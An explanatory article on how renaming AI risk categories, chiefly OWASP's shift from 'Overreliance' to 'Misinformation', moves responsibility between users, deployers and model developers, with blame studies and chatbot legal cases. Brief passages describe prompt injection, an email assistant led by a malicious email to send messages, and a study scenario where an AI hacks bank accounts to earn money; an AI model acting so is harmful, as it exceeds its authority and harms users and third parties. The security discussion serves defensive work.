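# How renaming AI risk categories shifts responsibility between users, deployers and developers

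## How a risk category assigns responsibility

A risk taxonomy is a list of categories for the risks or harms of a technology. Many exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Security groups rank the weaknesses of AI products, editors of incident databases file reports of harm under headings, legislatures define classes of system that need special care, and AI companies list the capabilities they consider dangerous. The people who maintain these taxonomies often revise them. They may rename a category, with or without changing what it covers, merge categories, or reclassify some conduct or harm by moving it to a category that carries different duties. Such changes can alter who appears to have caused a harm and whom people expect to prevent it.

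### One wrong answer under three labels

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey scenario in which a small restaurant uses an AI chatbot to answer questions about its opening hours. The chatbot gives a customer the wrong hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. At least three labels would fit this event in a database of AI incidents.

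| Label on the record | Cause | Party at fault | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User overreliance | The customer trusted the answer without checking it | The customer | A warning beside the chat window; advice to phone ahead |
| Model misinformation | The model produced false content and presented it as fact | The company that built the model | Better training; answers drawn from a verified source |
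| Inadequate testing by the deployer | The restaurant put the chatbot online without trying it on ordinary questions | The restaurant | Tests before launch and after every change of hours |

All three descriptions can be true at once. The harm depended on a false answer, a customer who believed it and a restaurant that had not caught it, and each label names one of these conditions. "Model misinformation" leaves responsibility more open than the other two labels because it names a thing rather than a person or company. Someone still has to decide whether the company that trained the model or the one that failed to give the chatbot the current timetable is responsible for the model's output. In practice, the security organisation OWASP has used both "overreliance" and "misinformation" as headings in its list of risks for applications built on language models.

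People who judge such events without any label disagree in similar ways about who is responsible. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports interviews about several scenarios in which an AI system behaved badly towards someone. In every scenario, some participants blamed the human in the conversation, most often for not understanding what the system could and could not do. One participant said, "I would have actually gone to another model." Others blamed the programmer or developer as the source of anything the technology might do.

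### Who holds which role

The model developer trains the model that generates the text. The application builder makes a product around a model, often one that another company trained. In the restaurant's case, this might be a firm that sells ready-made chatbots to small businesses. The deployer is the organisation or professional that puts the system to use under its own authority, here the restaurant. The user operates the system or reads its output. An affected person is anyone the system harms or evaluates, whether or not they used it. The customer is both a user and an affected person, while a friend who came along for dinner is only an affected person.

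One company can hold several roles. OpenAI trains models and sells ChatGPT, so it is both a model developer and an application builder. If such a company also uses its own chatbot to answer its customers' complaints, it is a deployer too. A restaurant owner who can program might build the restaurant's chatbot on a rented model and be both application builder and deployer. A rule for deployers covers what a company does as a deployer, but may not cover what it does as a developer. The terms for these roles can also change. Drafts of the EU AI Act used the word "user" for what the final law calls a deployer.

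Each party can respond to the wrong answer differently. The customer can phone the restaurant. The restaurant can test the chatbot and correct the hours. The application builder can make the software look up the hours instead of having the model generate them. The model developer can reduce hallucination, in which a model presents false content as fact, across every product that uses the model, but it probably doesn't know this restaurant exists. A label that assigns the remedy to the wrong party may therefore create a duty that party cannot carry out well.

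### Four kinds of responsibility

Being "responsible" for a harm can mean causing it, taking the blame for it, having to prevent it or having to pay for it. In the restaurant case, each could fall to a different party. The model's output caused the wasted journey. The customer's friends may blame the customer for not phoning. The application builder may have a contractual duty to keep the opening hours current. The restaurant may compensate the customer with a free dinner.

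*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, draws on a theory by Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. If the theory is right, a label that implies someone had a duty to prevent a harm also shifts blame toward them. For example, "inadequate testing by the deployer" implies that the restaurant should have tested the chatbot and could have.

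Payment is less closely tied to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harms caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. The paper itself compares how people divide fault when they can assign some to the AI system with how they divide it when that option is removed. The comparison matters in practice because an AI system has no money. If jurors assign it a share of the fault, a person or company has to pay that share, or the injured person is not compensated for it.

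### Naming, ownership and the moral crumple zone

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a work in the sociology of law, describes how an injury becomes a dispute through naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is attributing the injury to the fault of another person or an organisation. Claiming is voicing the grievance to that party and asking for a remedy, and a dispute begins when the party refuses all or part of the claim. In the paper's example, asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years of installing insulation.

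Most injuries drop out at the early steps, partly because people blame themselves. According to Felstiner and colleagues, people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. They proposed this as a framework for research and relied on other people's studies for evidence. If the framework applies to the restaurant, a customer who accepts "overreliance" as the name of the problem will seldom ask the restaurant for anything.

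The injured person rarely chooses a problem's official name. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), Joseph Gusfield says a group "owns" a public problem when it has the authority to define it for everyone else. He also separates causal responsibility, a belief about what produced the problem, from political responsibility, the obligation to do something about it. His case study is drinking and driving. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of the book, explains that research and policy centred on the "killer drunk" and traced car accidents to the individual motorist's moral failings. Social institutions and the physical environment received less attention. Gusfield regarded that emphasis as a political and ethical choice that the facts about crashes did not require.

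Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star extended the point to classification in general in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of systems ranging from the international list of diseases to racial categories under apartheid. They argued that every category emphasizes some points of view and hides others, and that people stop noticing the choice once the system becomes routine.

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure may have had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly takes the blame for the failure, but this protects the technology's reputation instead of a person.

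One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish observes that this phrase generally means the operator's error. But humans had also designed the control room, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged at the start of the accident.

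In an early attempt to fix such a category, the aviation accident investigator Jerome Lederer, whom Elish quotes, objected in 1974 that "pilot error" did not explain why a crash had happened. He wanted narrower headings, including error induced by the aircraft's design and error caused by the environment. The pilot makes the mistake under either heading, but an investigator who uses the design heading has to examine the cockpit.

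Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed a computer mistake, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Her argument is about public perceptions, mainly American ones, and does not address legal liability.

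### Experiments on wording and blame

Some of the best evidence on whether wording shifts blame comes from road safety. For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three versions of a news article about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. The first imitated ordinary coverage by referring to an "accident" and "a pedestrian struck by a car". The second referred to a "crash" and "a driver striking a pedestrian". The third kept the focus on the driver and added context about earlier deaths in the city, high traffic speeds and a lack of streetlights. Readers then divided the blame, chose a punishment and rated safety measures.

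The driver-focused text reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to the summary in BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), but it did not increase support for changes to infrastructure. Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes* reports that 85.3% of readers supported such changes after reading the pedestrian-focused text and 85.2% after reading the driver-focused one. Support was higher, at 93.4%, among readers of the version that added context about the road.

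The texts differed in content as well as grammar. In BikePGH's reprint, only the pedestrian-focused version mentions the victim's dark clothing, so omitting that detail may explain some of the fall in victim-blaming. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola's German replication (2025), in *Language Matters*, gives a cleaner comparison. It had 1,537 participants, and its first two versions gave the same basic information, including that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian.

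| Response | Ordinary wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility given to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who thought no penalty appropriate | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Support for a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |

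Rewording alone reduced the pedestrian's share by 4.5 percentage points, a small but real effect of just under a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding context reduced it by a further 11.2 points, though this version also dropped the claim that the driver had overlooked the victim. Neither experiment changed only a single word, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a new name does. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola mention earlier research suggesting that the English word "accident" may have little influence on whether people think a crash was preventable.

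In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, a study prompted by a computer-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how the description of an AI affects who is held responsible for its art. In the main experiment, about 320 people (a number inferred from the test statistics) read how an AI artwork was made. One version described the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the other described it as an artist itself. Readers of the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist who had used it. The shifts were roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the AI, 0.35 for the technologist and 0.4 for the artist. When readers divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the second version also raised the technologist's share and lowered the artist's.

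Responsibility moved from the system's user towards its developer. But the "artist" version also had the AI act more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of human-like language and independent behaviour. An AI's behaviour can affect how people assign blame. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. Participants rated only the AI and the user, so the study cannot show how much blame they would have given the system's developer.

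A larger and more recent study found that wording about AI had almost no effect on how people assign responsibility. Hou and colleagues had participants in the United States read several pages describing language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or neutral terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, "the developer or deployer" and the AI system by responsibility in short scenarios like the restaurant's. Across 718 usable responses, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on any of the three rankings with the two technologies combined. A separate group read alarming articles about AI catastrophe. Their confidence in safety testing fell, but their rankings of the user and of the developer or deployer hardly changed.

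The two AI wording experiments are compatible because they changed different texts. Epstein and colleagues reworded the account of the event that readers then judged, which resembles changing the label on an incident record. Hou and colleagues reworded background reading and asked about other events, which is closer to a new term entering general use. Their questionnaire also combined the developer and the deployer into one answer, so it could not have detected a shift of blame between them.

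### What to ask of a renamed category

None of these experiments tested an official list on people who use one in their work. The participants were members of the public who read a short text and gave an opinion, whereas an engineer reads a security checklist, or a lawyer a statute, to find out what someone has to do. A revision could change what these readers do without changing anyone's opinion about blame. For instance, a company might drop a test because the entry requiring it was removed. A revision could also leave their conduct unchanged. Comparing the old and new texts shows how the written duties changed, but claims about what happened afterwards need separate evidence.

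Four questions separate these matters in a particular case.

1. Whom does the definition name as the cause? "Users trust false output" and "the model produces false output" can describe the same failure with different subjects.
2. Who must carry out each mitigation, that is, each measure meant to prevent the harm or reduce it? The answer need not match the definition. An entry can present the user's trust as the problem and still leave most of the work to the application builder.
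3. Who faces the sanction, in the examples that accompany the category or in law? This includes whoever pays damages or loses the right to sell a product.
4. What do people count or study afterwards? If a database has no heading for a deployer's failure to test, its editors may record a thousand wrong answers and be unable to say how many a test would have caught.

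## From "overreliance" to "misinformation" in the OWASP security list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its best-known document ranks ten serious risks to web applications. Since 2023 it has also published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The second edition, called the 2025 edition, came out in November 2024, and a third followed in August 2026. Each entry defines a risk, gives examples and lists mitigations. The ninth entry was "Overreliance" in 2023 and "Misinformation" in the 2025 edition.

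Hundreds of security specialists write the list and vote on its order. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition, it said the project behind the list had more than 30,000 members, and it welcomed four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at another security company, Exabeam. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. In Gusfield's terms, a professional group owns this problem, and some of its leaders and sponsors sell products that address it.

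The list has no legal force. But according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline and cite it in procurement questionnaires and audit findings.

### Where the failure begins

In both versions of the ninth entry, a model produces something false, someone believes it, and harm follows. OWASP first treated the belief as the vulnerability, and later the false output.

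OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM09: Overreliance*, describes a model giving erroneous information in an authoritative manner. The damage comes when "people or systems trust this information without oversight or confirmation", and can include a security breach, legal trouble and misinformation. In the 2025 entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, misinformation is the vulnerability itself, and it occurs as soon as a model produces false or misleading information that appears credible. Overreliance is now "a related issue" that makes the impact worse.

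| | "Overreliance" (2023) | "Misinformation" (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | Trust in false output without oversight or confirmation | False or misleading output that appears credible |
| Role of the other term | Misinformation is one possible result | Overreliance worsens the impact |
| Explanation of the false output | Hallucination | Hallucination, biases from training data, incomplete information |
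| Who trusts it | People or systems | Users |
| Common examples | Two, each pairing false output with missing checks | Four, each describing what the model does |
| Consequences in the examples | Copyright trouble, loss of trust, security flaws, disinformation | Two successful lawsuits against companies, trouble in court, patients harmed, security flaws |

The new definition makes the vulnerability easier to test for. Under the 2023 wording, a tester would have to know how people or other software handled a chatbot's answers before deciding that the application was vulnerable. The tester can ask the chatbot questions and count the false answers under the 2025 wording, but learns little about whether anyone would act on them.

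The old title suggested that users were more to blame than the old text did. The first 2023 example concerns a system "designed without proper checks and balances", which criticises the application builder. Those who rely too much on AI in the 2023 entry are mostly organisations and their staff. The attack scenarios feature a news organisation that relies heavily on a model to write articles and software teams that accept a model's code, and none involves a member of the public who trusted a chatbot.

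OWASP rewrote a scenario that appears in both editions. Programming assistants sometimes recommend a code package that does not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under that name, and a programmer who follows the recommendation installs it. In 2023 OWASP described a programmer who did this while "trusting the AI", and concluded that people should cross-check such suggestions. The 2025 version starts with the attackers, who question popular assistants to learn which false names come up most often. Programmers still install the package unknowingly, but the scenario no longer includes the advice to cross-check.

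In the other 2025 scenario, which involves no attacker, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP attributes this to "insufficient oversight and reliability of the LLM system". The word "misinformation" draws attention to the model, but the company that deployed it is held liable.

### Who has to carry out the mitigations

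Each edition lists eight mitigations. OWASP phrases most of them as commands without saying who should carry them out, so the last column below is an interpretation based on who would have the access and authority to do so.

| Mitigation | 2023 | 2025 | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review outputs regularly and compare several answers to one prompt | Yes | No | Application builder, with the deployer for routine review |
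| Split complex tasks among several agents | Yes | No | Application builder |
| Retrieve verified information while generating an answer | No | Yes | Application builder |
| Fine-tune or otherwise adapt the model | Yes | Yes | Application builder, sometimes the model developer |
| Validate outputs automatically | Yes | Yes | Application builder |
| Design interfaces with filters, labels and warnings | Yes | Yes, with limits on the intended field of use | Application builder |
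| Communicate risks and limitations | Yes | Yes | Application builder or deployer |
| Adopt secure coding practices | Yes | Yes | The organisation whose programmers use the model, as deployer |
| Cross-check outputs against trusted sources | Yes, by nobody in particular | Yes, by users and trained human reviewers | Unassigned in 2023; deployer and users in 2025 |
| Train users to verify output and think critically | No | Yes | Deployer, with users attending |

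On this reading, the number of items that fall mainly to the application builder went from five to four, while the number that fall mainly to the deployer, alone or with its users, went from one to three. These changes are small, but they conflict with the change of title, because OWASP made the model's output the core of the problem while giving users more to do. The 2023 text had a bare instruction to cross-check output with trusted sources. In the 2025 text, OWASP tells organisations to encourage users to do this and adds "comprehensive training for users" on the limits of language models and the need to verify their output.

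Neither edition has a mitigation that only a model developer could carry out. The closest is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. But OWASP's 2023 recommendation contrasts "generic pre-trained models" with tuned ones, which is advice for someone adapting another company's model. The list has no developer-only mitigations because OWASP wrote it for people who build and secure applications. A reader who saw only the title "Misinformation" might wrongly expect the list to include duties for the company whose model generates the falsehoods.

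What user training can achieve depends on who the users are. A law firm can train its lawyers before they use a chatbot, but the restaurant with the wrong opening hours cannot train its customers and can do little more than put a warning beside the chat window. The new item therefore adds less than it appears to for applications open to the public, and the work returns to whoever can make the answers more accurate.

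### The reason for the new name

OWASP gives no reason for the new name in the 2025 entry. The specialists Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros discussed the revision on a podcast, but the episode summary in ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* does not mention this entry. Respan interprets the renaming as a shift of focus from user behaviour to the output. This fairly describes the definition but not the mitigations, and because it is an outsider's reading of the text, it is not evidence of what OWASP intended.

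The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, still uses the old term in its guidance on AI "overreliance". The guidance advises organisations to require human review of high-impact outputs, such as customer advice or policy decisions. It tells technical staff to link answers to their sources, and to avoid systems in which a model's response automatically triggers a payment, an email or a change of security settings. The label appears to blame the user, but the guidance gives most of the work to organisations and technical staff.

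### Three disputes over false output

OWASP's 2025 examples of misinformation include two real legal cases. Courts and tribunals reached different answers about who should bear the consequences, for reasons that neither "overreliance" nor "misinformation" describes.

The first is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed and filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions. The federal court in New York ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, and the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

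In OWASP's one-sentence account, ChatGPT fabricated the cases and this led to "significant issues in court". The account omits the lawyers, although the court sanctioned them. "Overreliance" describes their part better. Schwartz testified that he had believed ChatGPT could not be making cases up. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

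Even "overreliance" leaves out that the lawyers stood by the false citations after Avianca and the court questioned them. This mattered to the judge, Castel, who found that they had acted in bad faith. He indicated in his ruling that they would have been in a much better position if they had admitted the problem early. The lawyers were also not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because they could have prevented the failure by looking up the citations in a legal database, which takes a lawyer minutes.

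The second case reversed the roles. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

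Air Canada made a version of the overreliance argument when it said Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer, which included a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its site, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

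The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which involves both OWASP labels. The claimant has to show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement without reasonable care, which resembles "misinformation". The claimant also has to show that they relied on the statement reasonably, so the tribunal must consider "overreliance" as well. The editor of a list, by contrast, can choose one label.

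The Air Canada decision is weaker evidence about language models than its place in OWASP's entry suggests. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the answer. The tribunal's reasoning rests on the airline's control of its own website, so it would also apply to a chatbot that repeated an outdated script. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

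Google made a broader version of the argument in a dispute over AI Overviews, the generated summaries it shows above some search results. A Munich court ruled on the dispute in June 2026. Air Canada had pointed to a particular page where the customer could have found the right answer, whereas Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough, a company could defend any false answer by citing AI's poor reputation, and would have less reason to improve its AI. The argument is also weaker when the summary is about someone other than the user. A business that a summary falsely accuses of fraud may lose customers, however sceptical its owner is about AI. Google develops the model and runs the search page, so the dispute cannot show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer.

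OpenAI was not a party in *Mata*, and no outside supplier of the chatbot was a party in *Moffatt*. In both cases, the loser already had a duty to the recipient of the false information. The lawyers owed one to the court, and the airline owed one to its customer. This fits Malle and colleagues' theory of blame, in which obligation and the ability to prevent the harm both matter. Two cases cannot confirm the theory, but they suggest that a category's name does not reliably predict who will pay.

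### From wrong answers to wrong actions

By 2026 many applications included AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending emails, editing files or running code. The 2026 edition of the Top 10 keeps the title "Misinformation" but widens the definition to account for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation now covers output that is wrong, misleading, incomplete or unsupported, and believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's next step. The entry rose from ninth place to seventh.

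In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security company Invicti quotes OWASP's explanation that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when a model's confident output drives a decision or a tool. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that inspects a company's code and reports faults. The model hallucinates a security flaw and files a report marked critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

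"Overreliance" would be a strange name for this failure. The engineer checked the output, as the old mitigations recommended, and the harm was the work of checking it. If anyone trusted the model too much, it was whoever let the assistant file critical reports without a filter. When one program passes the false claim to another that acts on it, there may be no user in a position to doubt it. The person who could have prevented the harm is then the one who connected the programs.

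OWASP's 2023 definition mentioned "people or systems" that trusted a model's false output. The 2025 definition began with the false output but narrowed the description of trust to users, and the 2026 entry widened it again. These earlier definitions do not support Invicti's account, which describes the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trust fluent output and the 2026 entry as a correction. Respan summarises the current risk as something downstream trusting a wrong answer, which is close to the 2023 idea, although the entry keeps its 2025 name.

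The mitigations that Infosecurity Magazine reports for the new entry include basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. Both are mainly jobs for the application builder. They fit OWASP's advice for the whole 2026 list, which is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told the security firm ReversingLabs that this moves the problem to a layer that security teams can control. The approach also lowers expectations of the model developer, who could reduce the rate of false answers in every application at once.

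The renumbering is a smaller problem for organisations that refer to risks by number. "LLM09" meant overreliance in the 2023 edition and misinformation in the 2025 edition, so a test filed under that code still covered roughly the same failure. In 2026 "LLM09" means weaknesses in the databases that applications search for relevant text, and misinformation is "LLM07". Respan recommends recording the edition beside every code. Otherwise, a supplier using the new list to answer an old questionnaire could report on the wrong risk.

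### How incident data moved the entry

Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built automated classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 records, or 86%, contained enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking, and the incident data one-quarter. According to the project's leaders, one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgment, but it should be able to move an entry when the two differ widely.

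The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh because the vote carried more weight. It overtook three entries (improper output handling, vector and embedding weaknesses, and the entry formerly called system prompt leakage) and fell behind one, unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs.

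Prompt injection had the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it first, but incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. In a prompt injection, text that the model reads, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, changes the model's behaviour in ways the application builder did not intend.

The published weights do not fully explain how it stayed first. If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks using those weights, an entry ranked first by voters and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would score 2 if both ranked it second, and this lower score would put it first. The actual order therefore suggests either that OWASP used scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead among voters could outweigh a poor result in the data, or that the editors applied some further judgment.

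### What the gap says about attention

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, attributes the gap over misinformation to habit: practitioners are used to thinking about attackers who inject instructions, steal data or corrupt a model's training, and a wrong answer needs no attacker. This is plausible, since voters whose job is to keep intruders out may regard false answers as a matter for the product team or the lawyers. The voters may also have been judging something other than frequency. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has gone wrong. Someone who expects one successful injection to do more damage than a hundred wrong answers could rank injection first without disputing the incident data.

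Mend.io says that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker. The ranking data cannot support that, because it counts incidents and gives a fabricated citation the same weight as a stolen customer database. Infosecurity Magazine more carefully describes misinformation as one of the top threats by "incident occurrence".

The vote also provides a rough check on whether the new name drew attention to the problem, and there is no sign that it did. The entry ranked ninth under both names, "Overreliance" and "Misinformation". About 21 months after the second edition, voters still placed it near the bottom, and it rose only because OWASP had started to count incidents. The new name may still have had some effect, since practitioners might have ranked the entry even lower without it.

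### The limits of the counts

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The count would then reflect how much companies spend on defence and understate the danger. A low count would therefore be no reason to cut defences, just as a town with good flood barriers should not remove them because it records few floods.

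But the count would also be low if successful injections were rare for other reasons, if companies kept them secret, or if investigators recorded only the stolen data and filed the case under information disclosure. Invicti calls the low count a sign that "the defenses are working", but the incident data can't show which explanation is right. Invicti's explanation also means that a low count can't be evidence against the voters' first choice, even though OWASP introduced the data to test their judgment.

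The high count for misinformation also needs caution, because false output is often easy to notice and report. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has a strong reason to expose it, and the exposure goes into a public court record. An injection that quietly copies a company's emails may leave no public trace. The sources also record different things. Vulnerability databases mostly list software flaws, whether or not anyone exploited them, while a database of AI harms lists events that hurt someone. A combined count mixes the two and depends partly on how many records each source contributed.

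Sorting the records introduces further error. OWASP relied on automated classifiers, which can disagree with human experts about an incident's category. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models for a similar task. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the models' ratings with expert consensus on ten incidents, partly to learn which taxonomies cause the most difficulty. Ten incidents are enough to reveal some obvious problems but too few to estimate an error rate across thousands of records.

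The categories also affect the totals. Both the 2023 and 2025 versions of the ninth entry listed insecure code from programming assistants as an example. According to Respan, the 2026 edition puts such code under improper output handling. If the classifiers followed that boundary, a programmer's unchecked use of bad code would no longer count toward misinformation, though it was once a standard example of overreliance.

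A count of misinformation incidents also doesn't show who failed to act. It may include cases where a lawyer ignored a professional duty, an airline did not test its chatbot, or a builder let a model file reports unsupervised. To learn which remedy would have prevented the most harm, someone would have to record who could have checked the output in each incident and whether they tried. Testing for the defense effect would require companies to publish how many injection attempts they face and how many succeed, which vulnerability databases were not designed to record.

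## Mergers in the OWASP list: plugins, model theft and hidden instructions

Overreliance kept its own entry when OWASP renamed it, but some other problems on the 2023 list lost theirs. The list always has ten entries, so each new one must replace an old one. In the 2025 edition, OWASP added two entries, one on leaked instructions and one on the databases that applications search for relevant text. It also combined two older entries and dropped the one on plugins. The 2026 edition covers the same ten risks as the 2025 edition, but renames one and changes the rank of eight.

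| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | Kept |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Improper Output Handling | Renamed in 2025 |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Renamed and widened in 2025 |
| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Unbounded Consumption | Merged with Model Theft in 2025 |
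| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Supply Chain | Name shortened in 2025 |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Kept |
| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | No entry | No entry | Dropped in 2025; some advice reappears under Excessive Agency |
| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 3. Excessive Agency | Kept and widened |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Misinformation | Renamed and redefined in 2025 |
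| 10. Model Theft | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption in 2025; no entry of its own | Merged in 2025 |
| No entry | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Added in 2025; renamed and widened in 2026 |
| No entry | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added in 2025 |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places in 2026 and Excessive Agency rose three, as the security company DeepStrike points out, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency's climb the biggest of the year. Part of Unbounded Consumption's rise was a recovery, because denial of service had ranked fourth in 2023 and the entry that merged it with model theft started at tenth, model theft's old position.

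### From the plugin's author to whoever grants permissions

A plugin is software that a model can call to do more than write text, such as checking the weather or sending an email. OWASP's *LLM07*, the 2023 entry on "Insecure Plugin Design", focused on the people who write plugins. In its examples, a plugin accepts whatever the model sends without checking it, or assumes that every request came from the user and needs no further authorisation. OWASP addressed some of the advice explicitly to "plugin developers". It covered the use of other companies' plugins in the entry on supply chains.

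Excessive Agency covered a related problem. OWASP's *LLM08*, the 2023 version, describes a system that does damage because its developer, meaning the application builder, gave it more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The definition applies whatever the cause of the model's malfunction, such as hallucination or manipulation by an attacker.

OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises email. The application builder picks a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious email causes the model to use that function. The plugin may work as its author intended. OWASP suggests choosing a plugin that can only read mail, giving the assistant read-only access to the account, or having the user review each draft and press "send". The application builder would carry out the first two remedies, while the third gives the user a new task.

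The example appears in both the 2023 and 2025 editions, so OWASP already held the application builder responsible for excessive permissions before the 2025 edition dropped the separate entry for the plugin's author. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* mostly replaces "plugins" with "extensions", a broader term that also covers tools and skills, and includes some of the old advice.

| Advice in the 2023 plugin entry | Treatment in the 2025 Excessive Agency entry |
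|---|---|
| Check the type and range of every input | General advice to clean inputs |
| Plugin developers should follow OWASP's secure-coding standard | Kept, but addressed to nobody in particular |
| Test plugins thoroughly | Kept, as testing during development |
| Give plugins as little access and functionality as possible | Kept; Excessive Agency already had this in 2023 |
| Use suitable identities and authorisation | Kept; Excessive Agency already had this in 2023 |
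| Have users confirm any action by a sensitive plugin | Have a human approve high-impact actions |
| Follow OWASP's guidance on web programming interfaces | Absent |

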